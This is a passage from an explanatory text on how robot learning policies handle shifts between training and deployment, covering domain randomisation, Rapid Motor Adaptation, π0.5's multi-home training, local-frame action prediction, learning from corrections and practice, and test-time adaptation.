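Randomisation can cover only effects that the simulator contains. For a robot hand that turns a cube, *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2020) describes extra code to simulate play in the motors, delayed commands, wind, and a cube that sometimes gets stuck. *General Robot Dynamics Learning and Gen2Real* (2021) notes that work on dynamics usually randomises the parameters of one target robot and leaves out changes in how a robot's parts are connected. A policy trained this way may fail on an arm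 with an extra joint, even if it tolerates a worn joint.

### Why a wide range makes a policy timid

Training a policy on a wider range of conditions prepares it for more of them, but can make it perform worse in each. Suppose a robot pushes an object towards a target 5 cm away, and the table ends just beyond the target. The object slides a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$ after release, so the right speed $v$ depends on the friction coefficient $\mu$. A policy that doesn't know $\mu$ and must never push the object off the table has to choose the speed for the most slippery surface in its training range.

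| Friction range in training | Distance at the lowest friction | Distance when $\mu = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 only | 5.0 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 5.0 cm | 3.3 cm |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 5.0 cm | 1.7 cm |

On the same table, with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the policy trained on the widest range pushes the object only a third of the way.

Engineers must therefore choose the ranges carefully. They can measure a typical value for each parameter and set a fixed range around it, or use automatic domain randomisation, which adjusts the ranges during training. *Crossing The Gap* (2020) criticises earlier reports of successful transfer for understating how much engineers had tuned the simulator to each task. Most methods that choose the ranges automatically either needed data from the real robot or had, at the time, been tested only on transfer from one simulator to another.

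### Estimating the conditions from recent motion

The policy in the example is conservative because it has no information about the friction, but the robot's own movements could provide it. In an earlier example, a half-kilogram tool held 0.5 m from a joint made the joint sag by 0.0245 radians. The policy can calculate this sag by comparing the commanded and measured angles, then aim 0.0245 radians higher. A quarter-kilogram tool held 1 m away would cause the same sag. The measurement can't distinguish the two tools, but the same correction works for both.

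Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed for a four-legged robot, uses this principle. Training has two phases, both in simulation:

1. **The policy learns with the true conditions as an input.** The simulator supplies 17 values $e_t$, which describe the payload and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder $\mu$ compresses them into eight numbers, $z_t = \mu(e_t)$. The policy $\pi$ then chooses target joint angles, $a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$, from these numbers, the robot's current state $x_t$ and its previous action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.
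2. **A second network learns to estimate the eight numbers.** A physical robot has no access to $e_t$, so an adaptation module $\phi$ computes an estimate $\hat z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert\hat z_t - z_t\rVert^2$, since the simulator knows the correct $z_t$.

The second phase needs examples of bad walking as well as good. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the policy act on the module's estimates of $z_t$ during data collection and recorded the true values as labels, much as DAgger uses an expert's actions as labels. If the policy always received the true $z_t$, the robot would walk smoothly, and the module would never learn from the stumbles its own errors cause.

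The first phase took about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics processor, and the second took three hours. On the robot, the policy runs 100 times a second and the module runs ten times a second. The parameters of both stay fixed, and only the estimate $\hat z_t$ changes.

RMA's simulation tests used slightly more extreme conditions than its training, such as payloads of up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg. Conditions also changed during each attempt, about once a second on average.

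| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy with the true conditions | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation alone | 62.4% |
| Module that estimates the physical values themselves | 56.5% |
| RMA's policy without the module | 52.1% |
| Eight numbers tuned by trial and error during the test | 41.7% |

The module closed almost 90% of the gap between the policy without it and the policy given the true conditions. Domain randomisation alone produced what Kumar and colleagues call a "very conservative policy". Estimating the physical values directly did worse than estimating the eight numbers, probably because different combinations of values can produce the same motion. Tuning by trial and error took 40,000 time steps, or nearly seven minutes of walking, which is too slow for conditions that change every second.

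With RMA, the 12 kg physical robot carried loads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although the training loads had stopped at 6 kg. Without the adaptation module, it rarely fell with more than 8 kg but didn't move forward. With RMA, it also crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of attempts and walked down the stairs of a hiking trail in 70%, although its training included no stairs. The indoor comparisons used only five trials per method, so small differences between their success rates mean little.

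RMA handles changes in payload, friction, ground and motor strength if their effects resemble something in the simulator. It doesn't address changes in the camera image or the instruction, since this robot walked without a camera. It also responds only after a change has affected the motion, and sudden drops on stairs sometimes made the robot fall. In 2022, researchers applied the two-phase scheme to a two-legged robot and to a robot hand that rotates objects with its fingertips.

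### Training across many homes and robots

Simulators represent friction and mass better than the contents of an unfamiliar kitchen, so engineers can prepare robots for new rooms and objects by collecting real data in many places. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA model to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Two-armed wheeled robots supplied about 400 hours of demonstrations from around 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including fixed arms in homes, laboratory robots of various types, and images and text from the web.

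To test how much the variety of homes matters, the researchers trained versions of the model on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They used the same number of distinct examples for every version to separate the effect of the number of homes from that of the amount of data. They tested each version in mock homes on four tasks, such as putting dishes in the sink and making a bed.

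Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. With 104 locations, it was similar to that of a control model whose training included data from the test homes. Models trained without the data from other sources did much worse, whether they were trained on the same 104 locations or on the test homes. This suggests that models learn skills from broad data, as well as how to cope with new rooms.

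Different data sources helped with different shifts. Removing the data from other robots clearly lowered performance on the household tasks. Removing the web data made no significant difference on those tasks, but it did when the robot had to pick out a named object of a type that wasn't in the robot data, such as a funnel or safety goggles. In these tests, the named object was farther away than the other four, so a policy that couldn't use the instruction would be right at most about 20% of the time.

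Black and colleagues also tested the model in three real homes, with ten trials per task, and found results similar to those in the mock homes. The scores give credit for partial progress, so a robot that picks up all four dishes but puts only two in the sink earns six of eight points, or 75%. Physical Intelligence, which built the model, describes it as "far from perfect". Unfamiliar drawer handles remained a problem, and the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly.

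Broad training helps most with the kinds of variation in the data. After further training on a narrow task, a model may still be unable to recombine its skills, as Tsagkas and colleagues found when they tested π0.5 on swapped pairs of skill and object.

The company's 2026 model, π0.7, targets this weakness. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model's developers report early signs that it can recombine skills from training, and they credit how they trained it more than its architecture. Live in the Future's *Robotics* describes an April 2026 example in which the robot cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer, although only two training episodes involved an air fryer and neither involved cooking. This is a single demonstration, so it can't be compared with the repeated trials of π0.5 in unseen homes.

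### Predicting movements in a local frame

Some methods reduce the effect of one kind of shift by changing how a policy represents its actions. Most VLA models output movements along fixed axes. Suppose a robot has to pull a drawer open by 5 cm. If the drawer opens along the first axis, the movement is (5, 0). If someone turns the cabinet by 30 degrees, the movement becomes (4.3, 2.5). The policy therefore has to learn separate outputs for the same action relative to the drawer.

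MCF-Proto, a method from May 2026 that Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, describe, adds a local frame. From each observation, the network predicts a rotation $R_t$ and a movement $\Delta x_t^{\text{mcf}}$ in the rotated frame, then converts the movement back:

$$\Delta x_t = R_t\,\Delta x_t^{\text{mcf}}$$

With a suitable rotation, the local movement is (5, 0) for both positions of the cabinet. The network builds local movements by mixing a small set of learned patterns, called prototypes, which all tasks share. Training needs only ordinary demonstrations, without labels for the correct frame, because the loss compares the final movement $\Delta x_t$ with the operator's.

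The table compares MCF-Proto with the best of the eight other models in the study on each kind of change in LIBERO-Plus.

| Change | MCF-Proto | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 69.7% | 66.4% |
| Starting pose | 66.0% | 50.3% |
| Instructions | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| Light | 98.3% | 87.9% |
| Background | 93.3% | 92.4% |
| Sensor noise | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| Layout | 82.1% | 77.1% |

The improvement for new starting poses is substantial. The 3.3-point lead on camera changes is less convincing, because OpenVLA-OFT's published scores on those changes differ by the same amount: 59.7% in this study and 56.4% in the original evaluation. The comparison also omits the newer ABot-M0 and ΔWAM, and ΔWAM's reported score on starting poses is much higher.

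It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the local frame. Yang and colleagues tested the method's parts separately only on the standard LIBERO tasks, where an ordinary output layer succeeded in 93.8% of rollouts, the frame alone in 94.7%, the prototypes alone in 94.4% and the two together in 96.9%. On LIBERO-Plus, the method's lead was larger for changes in light than for changes of camera, although it isn't obvious how a rotated frame would help with light.

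A separate measurement suggests that the frame depends on the prototypes. The researchers measured the angle between the operator's direction of movement and the nearest axis of the predicted frame. With the frame alone, the angle averaged roughly 33 to 36 degrees, no better than the average of about 32 degrees for a randomly oriented frame. Adding the prototypes reduced the average to between 11 and 19 degrees.

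On a physical robot, MCF-Proto placed four test tubes in a rack in 38% of attempts, compared with 18% for π0.5. This task tested a long sequence of movements more than a change of conditions.

A local frame is designed for changes in geometry, such as a turned object or a new starting pose, but it can't correct for a heavier tool or a slippery object. The network also has to predict the frame from the camera image, so a large enough change of camera can still make it predict the wrong frame.

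### Learning from corrections and practice

None of these methods uses the robot's experience after deployment to improve the policy's parameters. The simplest way to do this is to fine-tune the policy on human corrections, as in HG-DAgger. This teaches the policy to recover from large mistakes, but people may correct rollouts inconsistently, and their corrections do little to speed up a hesitant robot.

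Reinforcement learning can also use the attempts in which nobody intervened. Early systems needed a great deal of practice. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of QT-Opt, which learned to grasp from more than 580,000 real attempts. Starting from a pretrained VLA model reduces this number. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a method called RECAP:

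1. The robot attempts a task many times. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct it.
2. A value function learns to predict the number of steps left until success. A failed attempt counts as a very large number.
3. The value function scores the robot's actions by how far they shortened the remaining task.
4. The policy trains on all the data, with an extra input that marks each action as good or bad. Human corrections always count as good.
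5. In use, this input is set to "good", so the policy produces the kind of action that earned that mark.

The score in step 3 is called the advantage. Let $V(o_t)$ be minus the predicted number of remaining steps, and let each step cost one point. Over $N$ steps that don't end the attempt, the advantage is

$$A = -N + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts 200 remaining steps when a robot begins to fold a sleeve, and 130 remaining steps after the robot has taken 50 more. The advantage is −50 − 130 + 200 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the prediction. If the shirt slips and the prediction rises to 210 instead, the advantage is −50 − 210 + 200 = −60. RECAP marks this second example as bad and keeps it, while many other methods would discard it or give it little weight.

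Amin and colleagues compared the policy trained with practice to a version trained only on earlier data and demonstrations. Practice more than doubled successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. When the robot folded T-shirts and shorts, its hourly output rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts, without human corrections. For assembling boxes, each round used 600 attempts the robot made on its own and 360 with human corrections. Output fell after the first round, then reached twice its original level after the second.

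Practice can also remove a specific mistake. The researchers laid a shirt on the table in a way that often led the original policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

These results show how much a policy can improve at a task under the conditions it practises in. In principle, practice can adapt a policy to any shift that lasts long enough, such as a worn gripper or a moved camera, because the new data include the shift's effects. But the main experiments did not introduce such a shift, or test the policy under a new shift after practice. In a demonstration, the robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. This is encouraging, but it was not a controlled comparison.

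Practice also takes much longer than the half second of motion that RMA needs. Each box had a ten-minute time limit, so one round of 960 attempts could take up to 160 hours of robot time, which is too long to adapt to a shift that lasts an afternoon.

### Forgetting and unsafe trial and error

Fine-tuning a robot on one task can damage its other skills, just as retraining a recommender on August data can worsen its predictions about winter coats. Small errors can also accumulate if each round of training starts from the previous round's model. Amin and colleagues therefore start every round from the original pretrained model and train it on all the data collected for the task so far. They found that this helped avoid drift, though they suggest that continuing from the latest model may also work.

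Even with restarting, a policy specialised in folding shirts can still lose the ability to make coffee. The main tests scored each specialised policy only on its own task, so they don't measure this loss. One precaution is to keep some older data in training. Black and colleagues, for example, kept training π0.5 on web data while specialising it for household tasks, to preserve its knowledge of objects and language.

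Trial and error can also damage a robot. A legged robot may fall if it tries an unsuitable step, whereas a recommender only loses a click when it suggests an unpopular song. Kumar and colleagues argue that collecting even three to five minutes of walking data on rocky ground may be infeasible with a policy that often fails. In their tests, they protected the robot by stopping after two trials if a method failed badly.

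RECAP limits this risk by starting from a policy that already behaves reasonably and exploring little beyond it. People watch some of the attempts and can take over. They also label the results and reset the scene. Offline reinforcement learning avoids new trials by training only on recorded attempts, but attempts recorded before a shift may not show what works after it.

### Updating a model without labels

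Test-time adaptation changes a model's parameters while the model is in use, without giving it the correct outputs to learn from. One approach recalculates the averages that a network uses to rescale its internal features. Suppose a feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, so the network subtracts 10 and divides by 2. If dim light lowers every value by 4, an image that would have had a value of 10 now has a value of 6, which the network rescales to −2 instead of 0. Recalculating the average from recent images gives 6, which restores the result to 0.

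The correction works if the light is the only reason the feature changed. But a robot's recent images all come from the same scene, so the feature may also be low because the arm has spent ten seconds above a black tray. The correction would then remove information about the tray.

Another approach adjusts the model's parameters to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. This can help when most of the predictions are right. But if a policy assigns 60% probability to passing an obstacle on the left and 40% to passing on the right, the update pushes it towards the left whether or not that side is blocked. The policy's next action then produces the next image used for the update, so a mistake can reinforce itself within one rollout.

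Robots can get correct outputs without human labels when a network predicts their next joint angles, because sensors measure the actual angles a fraction of a second later. These measurements can be used to correct a model of the robot's physics after a change in payload or wear, but they don't show which action the task requires. RMA uses the same kind of evidence without changing any parameters, so adaptation can't overwrite what it has learned.

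Some shifts don't show up in a robot's sensor data until they cause a failure. The camera can't see the longer gripper, for example, so no update based on images can correct the policy. If the gripper weighs the same as the old one, the joint readings may not reveal the change until the fingers hit the table.
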